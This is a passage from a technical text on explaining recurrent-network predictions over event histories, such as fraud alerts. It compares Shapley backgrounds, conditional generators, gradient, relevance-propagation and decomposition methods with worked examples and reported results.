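Even an exact Shapley value depends on the background, because a recurrent model cannot skip an event. If an analyst replaces event $t$ with a background event $b_t$, the model still computes $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, b_t)$, so the background event changes the state and may erase part of what it held. This is true even of a zero input, which in an LSTM leaves the forget gate at $\sigma(U_f a_{t-1} + b_f)$, a value that can be far from 1.

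Suppose a model has a memory cell that holds one number and outputs that number. A password change 50 steps before the prediction writes 1 to the cell. The 50 events after it write nothing and hold the forget gate at 0.99, so the output is $0.99^{50} = 0.605$. A zero event also writes nothing, but it sets the forget gate to 0.9. Replacing only the password change lowers the output from 0.605 to 0. Its Shapley value, however, is

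$$\frac{1}{51}\sum_{r=0}^{50} 0.9^{\,r}\; 0.99^{\,50-r} \approx 0.13,$$

where $r$ is the number of later events that are still zeros when the password change joins the coalition. In a random ordering, every value of $r$ from 0 to 50 is equally likely. Completeness assigns the other 0.475 to the 50 later events, which stored nothing. They get credit because they kept the gate further open than zeros would have. With a background that held the gate at 0.99, the password change would receive the full 0.605.

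A low score for a distant event can therefore result from the background events between it and the prediction. To check, an analyst can start from a real hidden state, feed the model a run of background events and measure how much of the state remains. The later section on known-answer tests includes a network whose hidden state is reset by a zero input. Deleting the event and passing $h_{t-1}$ to the next step avoids the extra update, but it moves all older events one step closer to the prediction and makes features such as "time since the last event" wrong.

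### Zeros and average events

With a background of zeros, the scores account for the difference between the model's output on the real sequence and its output on a sequence of zeros. This makes sense when zero means absence, as in a flag for a password change, but if the developer has standardised the features, zero means the training average.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested whether zeros are neutral. They trained ROCKET, a convolutional classifier, on each of 49 two-class datasets and gave each trained model a series of zeros. In 42 cases the model assigned one class a probability above 0.95, so the zeros acted as strong evidence for that class.

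They also compared backgrounds on the synthetic task from the previous section, whose hand-written rule adds the frequencies of two sine waves and checks whether the sum exceeds 60. The cosine similarity between the attribution scores and the known scores was −0.174 with a background of zeros, 0.708 with the average training series, 0.906 with the whole training set, and 0.911 with a series at the decision boundary. The boundary series was bound to do well here because the known scores measure each frequency relative to half the threshold. Le Nguyen and Ifrim recommend a background whose output is close to the reference value in the question, which is 0.5 for a two-class probability. In a regression version of the task with a reference value of 0, zeros did well, with a similarity of 0.922.

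TimeSHAP replaces removed events with an average event, so its attributions explain why this customer's score differs from that of a nonexistent customer whose every event is average. If 2% of events are password changes, the average event has a password-change flag of 0.02, a value that never occurs in the training data. Averaging can also cancel patterns, since waves that peak at different times average towards a flat line.

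### Events drawn from data

An analyst can instead fill the removed positions with the events that another sequence $X'$ has there, and average the output over many draws:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X'}\big[f(X_S, X'_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of removed events. The scores now compare this history with what other customers had in the same positions. Each inserted event is real, but the combination may be impossible. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data, in which a person who has never married receives the relationship "husband". Event histories have a similar problem because later events often summarise earlier ones. An analyst might replace a password change while a later event still has the feature "12 days since last password change".

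Conditional replacement avoids such contradictions. It draws the removed events from the distribution of what could have happened given the events that remain:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_S, X'_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X'_S = X_S\big].$$

These scores describe how much knowing an event helps predict the model's output. An event can be informative in this sense even if the model never uses it.

A two-step example shows the difference. The data follow $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$, where $x_1$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and have mean zero. The model outputs $f = x_2$ and does not use $x_1$.

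| Real events | Output with zeros or independent samples | Output with conditional samples |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | $\delta x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ |
| both | $x_2$ | $x_2$ |

With zeros or independent samples, adding $x_1$ never changes the output, so it scores 0 and $x_2$ receives everything. With conditional samples,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\delta x_1 - 0) + (x_2 - x_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta x_1 .$$

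If $\delta = 0.6$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the first event scores 0.3 and the second 0.7.

The score of 0.3 reflects mediated influence, because the first event made a high second event more likely and the model's output depended on the second. Direct influence is the effect of an event on the output when all other events stay the same. In a recurrent model, the direct influence of a past event has to pass through the hidden state. Mediated influence passes through the later events themselves, so it can appear in a model with no memory.

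The difference can be much larger in long histories. Suppose each of 100 events includes the customer's age, and the model uses age only from the last event. Under conditional replacement, any single event reveals the age, so all 100 events receive equal credit, and the first 99 together receive 99% of it. A fixed or independently sampled background gives all the credit to the last event.

*MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) measured this effect on synthetic movement data whose known distribution allowed exact scores of both kinds to be calculated for time windows. On data with short-lived correlation, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of about 0.75. On one periodic dataset, where every window contains nearly the same information, it was about 0.13, and the conditional scores were almost equal across windows.

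### A proposal to score only realistic inputs

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 preprint, argues that both mediated influence and unrealistic inputs lead to wrong explanations. It sets two conditions. First, scores may depend only on the model's behaviour on realistic inputs, so two models that agree on all such inputs must receive the same scores. Second, an event must score zero if it is independent of the output given all the other inputs.

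The preprint tests the conditions on three models:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

The data for $f_1$ and $f_2$ follow the noisy process above. The data for $f_3$ have no noise, so $x_2 = \delta x_1$ exactly. The bracket is therefore always zero, and $f_3$ equals $f_1$ on all realistic inputs. By the two conditions, $x_1$ should score zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero under $f_2$. The table gives the overall score of $x_1$.

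| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency and SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients and its temporal version | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

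ShapTime is another Shapley method for time series, and TS-MULE fits a linear model to versions of a series with some segments replaced. The next four methods use gradients, which the next section explains. The last three replace removed values with plausible ones.

According to the preprint's proof sketch, SHAP gives $x_1$ a nonzero score under $f_1$, whether the background is marginal (drawn independently of the remaining events) or conditional. In the table, however, KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP both score 0.00, which contradicts the claim for the marginal version and agrees with the two-step calculation. The appendix does not resolve the conflict, because it proves that a different quantity is positive, the average size of $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[f]$, which comes from conditioning on $x_1$ alone. With $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$, this quantity is the same for $f_1$ and $f_2$. The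 appendix then extends the result to any method whose score is at least a fixed multiple of that quantity, and lists SHAP and TimeSHAP among them without proving that they qualify. In this example, conditional SHAP qualifies with a multiple of one half, but marginal SHAP does not qualify.

The evidence against KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP is therefore their score under $f_3$, and whether that score is an error depends on the question being asked. The function can be rewritten as $f_3 = (\beta + \gamma)x_2 - \gamma\delta x_1$. A recurrent model that computes this must carry $x_1$ in its hidden state until step 2, where the two $\gamma$ terms cancel on realistic inputs. The gradient scores imply that $\gamma$ and $\delta$ both have magnitude 0.5. If $x_1$ has a standard normal distribution, its weight of 0.25 gives an average absolute score of 0.20, which matches the KernelSHAP result. If the question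 is whether the hidden state carried $x_1$, a score of 0.20 is correct and a score of zero would be misleading.

The second condition also conflicts with completeness in the noiseless data. Each event there determines the other, so each is independent of the output given the other, and the condition requires both to score zero even though the output varies. No method that satisfies completeness can do this. The preprint's proposed check for real data is to change an event while holding the rest of the window fixed; the forecast should stay the same if the event has no direct link to it. Under $f_3$, changing only $x_1$ does change the forecast, so this check would reject the answer that is correct under the first condition.

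The pass marks in the table are also fragile, since a score of 0.01 counts as a fail for TS-MULE on $f_1$ but a pass for Dynamask on $f_2$.

### Learned generators

Conditional replacement needs a model of the data, which is usually a trained generator. FIT is an early example for time series. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, score a set $S$ of features at step $t$ by how much of the change in the prediction it explains:

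$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two predicted distributions are. A recurrent generator fills in the missing features at step $t$ from the past and the features that remain at that step.

FIT scores an observation only for its effect on the prediction at the same step, so a password change 200 steps ago cannot receive a score for today's alert. This may also explain why FIT missed $x_1$ under $f_2$, where the prediction comes one step later. WinIT, from *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021), adds up an observation's effects on the predictions within a window of $N$ steps. $N$ must be at least 201 to include a prediction 200 steps later.

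Tonekaboni and colleagues compared FIT with replacement by random values on simulated data. In one task, the important observation is the feature that drives the outcome when a hidden process changes state. FIT separated important from unimportant observations with an area under the ROC curve of 0.798, where 0.5 is chance. Replacement with values sampled from each feature's own distribution scored 0.554, and replacement with uniform random values scored 0.538. On a simpler task with isolated spikes, FIT had a lower area under the precision-recall curve than replacement with sampled values (0.866 against 0.932). The result on the first task doesn't isolate the benefit of the generator, because FIT also subtracts the change over time, and the task defines importance by moments of change.

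Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) learns which values it can blur without changing the prediction much, for example by replacing them with a moving average of nearby values. Blurring suits vital signs better than transactions, where a moving average would turn one password change into several fractional ones.

GRAIL, by Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), divides a signal into named regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and describes each region by features such as its level and peak height. A Gaussian process, a probability model over curves, redraws a removed region so that it joins its neighbours smoothly. By default, GRAIL samples the removed region's features without regard to the other regions, so the replacement looks like part of a heartbeat but is not conditional in the sense of the two-step example. The user can sample those features from normal cases, the predicted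 class or a competing class to ask why the signal differs from normal or why the model chose one class over another.

Menadjiev and colleagues also tried drawing features conditionally, which changed none of the region scores because GRAIL removes or keeps whole regions when it scores them, leaving a removed feature with no other feature in its region to condition on. They also found that the generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate, most of all on the data where GRAIL's explanations had scored best, so a good explanation score is weak evidence of a good generator. All the models they explained were convolutional.

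### How the background changes measured faithfulness

Papillon and colleagues tested five backgrounds on real recordings of walking, heartbeats and sounds, with time windows as the players. They measured faithfulness by correlating, across many coalitions, the summed scores of the removed windows with the fall in the model's output. The last two rows of the table show learned conditional generators.

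| Background | Walking, model A | Walking, model B | Heartbeats | Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Training average | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Another recording | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Flow-matching model | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

For walking model B, changing the background from zeros to another recording raised measured faithfulness from 0.46 to 0.95. Papillon and colleagues tested each method with its own background, so this change altered both the explanation and the test, and the increase doesn't mean that the second explanation was twice as good. The walking data had only four windows, so the Shapley values were exact for every background. The faithfulness correlation therefore measures how close the windows' effects come to adding up under that background, rather than how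 accurate the values are.

A second measure, a deletion test, instead ranked the training average first for both walking models and the variational autoencoder first for heartbeats. On synthetic data, Menadjiev and colleagues held the explanations fixed, changed only how the test removed regions, and saw the results reverse completely. When their generator redrew the regions, faithfulness was 0.872 for GRAIL and −0.288 for integrated gradients. With unrealistic replacements, it was −0.184 for GRAIL and 0.568 for integrated gradients.

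A poor generator can reduce accuracy by more than conditional replacement improves it. Papillon and colleagues measured error as one minus the correlation between each method's time-window scores and the exact scores for its own kind of background. On their three synthetic datasets without periodic movement, the variational autoencoder had errors of 0.10 to 0.16, but the flow-matching model had errors of 0.29 to 0.41, about as large as the 0.28 to 0.41 from copying windows out of other sequences. Neither this study nor GRAIL included a recurrent model.

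### Adding events in time order

Ordinary Shapley values give equal weight to orders in which a transfer comes before the password change that made it possible. Frye and colleagues allow an analyst to weight the orders:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{events up to and including } i) - v(\text{events before } i)\big],$$

where $w(\pi)$ is the weight of order $\pi$ and the weights sum to 1. These asymmetric Shapley values still satisfy completeness, but two interchangeable events no longer have to receive equal scores. The analyst can fix the order only where it is known. The *shapr* (2025) software for R and Python supports such partial orders, in which several features can share a place.

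Frye and colleagues combine the weights with conditional replacement. In the two-step example, chronological order then gives $x_1$ the full $\delta x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2$ the remaining 0.4, which $x_1$ does not predict. Reverse order gives $x_2$ the whole output and $x_1$ zero. This removes mediated influence here, but it fails when the output depends only on the first event. If $f = x_1$ and both events have a variance of 1, reverse order gives $x_2$ a score of 0.6 because it helps to predict $x_1$, although the model never uses $x_2$.

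With a fixed background, the order in which real events replace background ones determines what lies between a distant event and the prediction when that event is added. In chronological order, all the later events are still background, so the password change in the memory-cell example scores only $0.9^{50} = 0.005$. In reverse order, the later events are already real, and the password change scores the full 0.605. Either order needs only $T + 1$ model outputs, or 140 for a history of 139 events, and no sampling of coalitions.

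Reverse order is therefore a useful supplement for estimating what the hidden state carried from a distant event. It is still biased, because when two events are each sufficient for an alert, it assigns all the credit to the more recent one. In the two-event fraud example from the first section, the password change scores 0.68 in reverse order and 0.08 in chronological order.

### Choosing a background and reporting its effect

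To find out what the model itself does with an event, an analyst should replace the event with a fixed or independently sampled background. Real events from many other sequences are usually the best default, since a zero is arbitrary and an average event may be impossible. The analyst should average the model's outputs over the sampled events instead of running the model once on an averaged event, because gates respond nonlinearly. Conditional replacement is better for finding which parts of a history predict the model's decisions, for example when a bank wants to know how early it could have foreseen an alert, but its scores should not be used as evidence of memory. Before using it, the analyst should test the generator on events it has not seen.

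A report should state the background, the number of draws, and the order of events if it is not random. It should also give the background's output $f(B)$, because the share of the total that a given score represents depends on $f(B)$.

Analysts should then repeat the calculation with at least one other plausible background. For a password change 200 steps before the prediction, the Shapley value might be 0.30 with average events, 0.22 to 0.35 across 50 sampled histories, and 0.04 with zeros. The first two results are consistent. The third is a reason to check the forget gates, because 200 zeros in a row may have emptied the state before the prediction.

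## Gradient and relevance methods for gated recurrent networks

A sampled Shapley explanation of a 139-event history can take 32,000 runs of the model. An analyst with access to the network's internals can often score every event in one or two passes. Gradient methods do this with derivatives, while relevance propagation and decomposition methods use the values of the gates and states.

### Gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients

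The gradient of the output with respect to event $x_k$ has one entry per feature, which is the rate at which the output changes with that feature. Analysts usually sum the squares or absolute values of these entries to get one score per event, commonly called saliency. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the sequence. These scores measure sensitivity and don't satisfy completeness.

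Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the feature's value and adds the products:

$$\phi_k = \sum_j x_{kj}\,\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_{kj}}.$$

This is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the event were replaced with zeros. For a different baseline, the formula uses $x_{kj} - b_{kj}$ instead of $x_{kj}$.

A straight line can be a poor guide to a curved function, so integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the path from the background to the real sequence:

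$$\phi_k = \sum_j (x_{kj} - b_{kj}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(B + s(X - B)\big)}{\partial x_{kj}}\,ds.$$

The scores sum to $f(X) - f(B)$. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) adds that scores can be compared across inputs only if the background output $f(B)$ is the same for all of them.

For the linear recurrence $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$ with a background of zeros, gradient times input and integrated gradients both give $a^{T-k}x_k$, the exact Shapley value. The two methods differ once the output is nonlinear. In the earlier example with inputs $(4, 0, 1)$ and an output capped at 1, the gradient is zero for every event because the state of 2 is above the cap. Integrated gradients gives $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$, the same as the Shapley values, because the state reaches the cap halfway along the path from the background. If the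 first input were 8, integrated gradients would give it 0.67 and the last event 0.33, but their Shapley values would stay at 0.5 each because either event alone would still reach the cap.

A program approximates the integral with a finite number of points, and steep functions need many. For a single input of 40 and an output of $\tanh(x)$, ten evenly spaced points give a sum of 0.28 instead of 1.00, because almost all of the rise happens in the first twentieth of the path. Comparing the scores' total with $f(X) - f(B)$ reveals this error. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) applied integrated gradients to an LSTM that classified restaurant and shop reviews, and numerical problems made the scores unusable for about 6% of the reviews. They also had to use a sequence of full stops as the background and divide each review's scores by their standard deviation, which gives up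 completeness.

### The product of Jacobians in a distant event's score

By the chain rule, the gradient for event $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_k}.$$

The middle factor is the product of Jacobians that makes long memory hard to learn, with one Jacobian for each step between the event and the prediction. In an LSTM, the direct path from cell to cell contributes

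$$o_T \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2 c_T\big) \odot f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{k+1} \odot \frac{\partial c_k}{\partial x_k}$$

to the derivative of the network's last output vector $a_T$. Indirect paths, in which the old state changes later gates and later content, can add to this or cancel it.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue from a similar product that LSTM saliency must vanish with distance. But their approximation includes the factor $o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_t)$ at every step, while the direct path passes through the output gate and the tanh only once, at the end. With forget gates of 0.99, output gates of 0.5 and cells near zero, their formula leaves 0.09% of the signal after ten steps, while the cell-to-cell path keeps 90%. Whether LSTM gradients vanish depends on the gates, so the claim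 that saliency vanishes needs experimental evidence.

Some methods differentiate with respect to past states instead of past events. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026) explains anomalies in a changing network of accounts or devices, which a GRU reads as a series of snapshots. It scores each past snapshot by the size of the gradient with respect to the state at that time, divided by the sum of these sizes over all past snapshots. The justification is that these gradients reflect the GRU's gates. But each state also carries information from earlier snapshots. In the recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, the gradient with respect to every past state is 1, so an empty snapshot gets the same score as one full of suspicious transfers. Dividing by the sum also makes the scores add up to 1, even if the history has almost no effect.

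### Forgotten events and saturated outputs

The gradient for a distant event can be small because the model has not retained the event, or because a unit is in the flat region of its activation function even though the event still matters. Suppose an event with value 4 occurs 63 steps before the prediction, all later inputs are zero, and the output is the tanh of the state. The table compares a model that keeps its whole state at each step with one that keeps 90% of it.

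| | Keeps 100% per step | Keeps 90% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | 4 | 0.0052 |
| Output | 0.9993 | 0.0052 |
| Gradient | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Gradient times input | 0.0054 | 0.0052 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.9993 | 0.0052 |
| Fall in output if zero replaces the event | 0.9993 | 0.0052 |

The two models' gradients are equal to two digits, although the event determines all of one model's output and almost none of the other's. Integrated gradients distinguishes the two cases here because its path starts at zero, where the tanh is steep.

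Gates can saturate too. If a password change has pushed a later input gate to 0.999, the gate's slope is about 0.001, and the password change gets almost no gradient through it. Yet removing the password change might close the gate and change the prediction completely. Integrated gradients detects this only if its path passes through the values at which the gate opens. Replacing the event, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs tests the effect directly.

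### The vanishing-saliency experiments

Ismail and colleagues tested the problem on artificial data. Each sequence had 100 steps and 100 features of random noise. They added 1 to a block of steps and features for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. They then trained networks to tell the classes apart and compared the saliency of each input with the known block, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1.

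| Position of the box | LSTM accuracy | LSTM similarity | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Similarity with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

For the early box, the LSTM's accuracy was close to guessing. It had not learned to use the box, so a saliency of zero there is correct. The same applies to three other datasets with several boxes or boxes in varying positions, on which the LSTM scored between 49% and 52%. The middle box is more informative because the LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly. Its state must therefore have carried information from the box across the last 30 steps, yet its saliency did not measurably overlap with the box.

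The measure weakens this result somewhat. It compares saliency with the absolute input values, including noise, so it depends on the size of the gradients as well as their position. A confident classifier with a saturated output could therefore score near zero even if its largest gradients fell inside the box.

A second experiment, on brain scans, avoids this difficulty. Volunteers performed a task in the scanner and then rested, and an LSTM was trained to identify the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the end of each recording held no useful information about the task. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the LSTM's most salient tenth came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing inputs marked as salient by a different network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6%. The LSTM was evidently using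 early inputs that its own gradients ranked too low.

### Attempts to restore the distant gradient

Input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues proposed, changes the network. At each step $t$, an attention mechanism computes weights over all inputs so far, and the LSTM cell receives a fixed number of weighted averages of those inputs in place of $x_t$ alone:

$$M_t = A_t X_{1:t}, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_{1:t}^\top)\big).$$

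Here $X_{1:t}$ has one row per input, and each row of $A_t$ sums to 1. Every past event is thus a direct input to the cell at the last step, so its gradient no longer passes through a long chain of Jacobians. When Ismail and colleagues applied the attention only to the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer but still faded.

The shortcut makes saliency scores harder to use for studying memory. An event can now reach the prediction without passing through the hidden state, so a large score for it no longer shows that the state carried it. The new network is also a different model, so its saliency map doesn't explain the LSTM already in use.

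Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, kept the architecture and changed the training. Their procedure finds the features with the smallest gradients, replaces them with random values to make a masked input $\tilde X$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The second term penalises a model whose prediction changes when features with small gradients change. In a new test with early, middle and late boxes, the saliency of a normally trained LSTM was more accurate the later the box came. With guided training, the LSTM's saliency identified the box wherever it was.

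Results on a wider benchmark of ten artificial datasets were much less favourable. The table gives the precision and recall of integrated gradients minus those of a random ranking, so a negative value means the method did worse than chance.

| Network | Precision, normal training | Precision, guided training | Recall, normal training | Recall, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
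| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.198 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.233 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.210 |

All six gradient-based methods had below-random precision on the plain LSTM, with or without guided training. Adding input-cell attention made a far larger difference than guided training. Low precision could also mean the LSTM hadn't learned some of the tasks, as with the early box in 2019.

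Guided training can also teach a model to ignore distant events that matter. If such an event has a tiny gradient, the procedure will mask it, and the model can satisfy the penalty by no longer using it. The classification loss discourages this only where no other feature can replace the event. Guided training also took about 3.3 times as long for an image classifier (124 epochs of 75 seconds instead of 118 epochs of 24 seconds) and needed twice the memory.

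Temporal saliency rescaling needs no retraining. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), a paper on lung scans, describes how the method masks one time step, recomputes the saliency map, and takes the total change in the map as that step's relevance. It then does the same for each feature within the step and multiplies the two results. With plain gradients, this would separate the two models in the example above. Masking the event in the saturated model raises the gradient at every step from 0.0013 to 1, whereas masking it in the forgetful model changes almost nothing. In a linear recurrence, however, plain gradients don't depend on the inputs, so every event would get a relevance of zero. Integrated gradients avoid that problem but multiply the computation, since 139 events with 10 features can require more than 1,500 maps.

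### Relevance propagation through a gate

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network, so that each unit hands on to its inputs what it received. For a weighted sum, the rule is proportional. An input with activation $a_j$ and weight $w_j$ receives

$$R_j = \frac{a_j w_j}{\sum_i a_i w_i + \epsilon}\,R,$$

where $R$ is the relevance of the sum and $\epsilon$ is a small number, with the sign of the sum, that prevents division by zero. The bias counts as one of the inputs and keeps its share. The rule becomes unstable when contributions cancel. If two inputs contribute 3.0 and −2.9 to a sum of 0.1, they receive 30 and −29 times the relevance of the sum.

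Gated networks also multiply values. The new content of an LSTM cell is a gate $\sigma(z_g)$ times a signal $\tanh(z_s)$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are weighted sums. No single rule for dividing relevance between the gate and the signal is obviously right, and Arras and colleagues compare several. The table shows how much each rule assigns to the gate and to the signal when relevance of 0.60 arrives at the product, for two pairs of values.

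| Rule | Gate, signal when $z_g = 2$, $z_s = 1$ | Gate, signal when $z_g = -1$, $z_s = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0, 0.60 | 0, 0.60 |
| Half each | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Proportional to $z_g$ and $z_s$ | 0.40, 0.20 | −3.00, 3.60 |
| Proportional to absolute values | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.27, 0.33 |

For the second pair, the proportional rule gives two large scores of opposite sign, because $z_g$ and $z_s$ nearly cancel. It also gives a score of zero to a gate with $z_g = 0$, although that gate is half open.

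Arras and colleagues favour assigning all of a product's relevance to the signal. They argue that relevance should explain the distance from a nearby point where the product is zero. Because a logistic gate never reaches zero, the signal must be zero at that point and therefore accounts for the whole difference. They also tested the rules on a bidirectional LSTM by deleting up to five words, in order of relevance, from each of 1,849 film-review sentences. The all-to-signal rule did about as well as occlusion at finding the words that supported a correct classification. The other three rules did little better than deleting words at random.

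The all-to-signal rule fails, however, when an event acts only through a gate. Arras and colleagues trained a modified LSTM to predict the reward in a small game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The network stored the moneybag and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The all-to-signal rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, while the half-each and proportional rules both assigned relevance to the moneybag. A fraud model could work the same way if an old password change opened the gate that lets a new transfer count. It is therefore worth rerunning the model with an event replaced if that event scores zero under the all-to-signal rule but clearly above zero under the half-each rule.

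Relevance also shrinks with distance. If new content depends only on the current event, the all-to-signal rule scores an event $k$ steps back in proportion to what it wrote to the cell times the product of the $k$ forget gates since then. This resembles the gradient's direct path without the slope of the final tanh. In the saturated example, the event would receive the full 0.9993.

### Splitting the final state

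Contextual decomposition, the method of Murdoch and colleagues, runs the network forwards and splits every state into two parts. For a chosen event or phrase, it writes

$$c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t, \qquad a_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t,$$

where the $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone and the $\gamma$ parts from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other events. If the class scores are $W a_T$, the phrase's score is $W\beta_T$.

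To carry the split through a tanh or a gate, the method averages over the orders in which the terms could enter, a small Shapley calculation inside each unit. For two terms,

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\Big(\tanh(y_1) + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

With $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2$, the parts are 0.396 and 0.599, which add up to $\tanh(3) = 0.995$. The method then multiplies out the products of gates and contents and assigns each term to $\beta$ or $\gamma$. It does not split the output gate, because doing so brought no improvement.

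The main benefit is that phrases get their own scores. For "used to be my favorite", the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Kersten, Wong and colleagues (2021) later extended the method to attention in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* and used it to compare how language models link a verb to a distant subject.

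However, the treatment of interactions can understate the contribution of distant events. At steps after the phrase, contextual decomposition assigns to $\gamma$ any part of the forget gate that comes from the current input. In the memory cell from the previous section, a password change writes 1 and the next 50 events hold the forget gate at 0.99, while the bias alone would set it to 0.9. Contextual decomposition multiplies the password change's part by only 0.9 at each step, so its final score is 0.005. The other 0.600 of the output goes to $\gamma$, even though the cell's content came entirely from the password change. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies this allocation of interactions as a source of error separate from the approximation of the nonlinear functions.

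Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, use a simpler split. They write the update as $h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old state that the network keeps and $\tilde h_t$ is what it adds. Substituting each state into the next gives event $t$ the score

$$\phi_t = W\Big[(h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_T\Big].$$

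For a GRU, $\alpha_t = 1 - z_t$ and the split is exact. Suppose a GRU with a single state value has states 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, and keeps 0.9 of its previous state at step 2 and 0.5 at step 3. The first event's score is $0.80 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.36$, the second's is $(0.70 - 0.72) \times 0.5 = -0.01$, and the third's is $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$. These scores sum to the final state of 0.65.

For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate $\alpha_t$ by $f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$, which treats the tanh of the cell state as the cell state itself. This can give earlier events higher scores. If three events each add 1 to the cell state while the forget and output gates both stay at 1, their scores are 0.76, 0.20 and 0.03, because the first event moves the tanh most of the way to its limit of 1.

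Du and colleagues tested faithfulness on 142 film reviews with two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher score and measured how much the predicted probability fell.

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive decomposition | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Additive decomposition without forgetting | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
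| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Gradient | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |

Including the keep factors clearly helped. The lead over gradient times input was small for the GRU. The test offered only two parts to choose from, so it provides little evidence about long histories.

Additive decomposition has the same limitation as the all-to-signal rule. It gives the current event all the credit for the new content $\tilde h_t$, which also depends on the old state. In the extreme case, a network could preserve an old event by rewriting it at every step. The last event would then receive nearly the whole score, even though the information came from the old one.

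### Relevance through the memory of a temporal graph network

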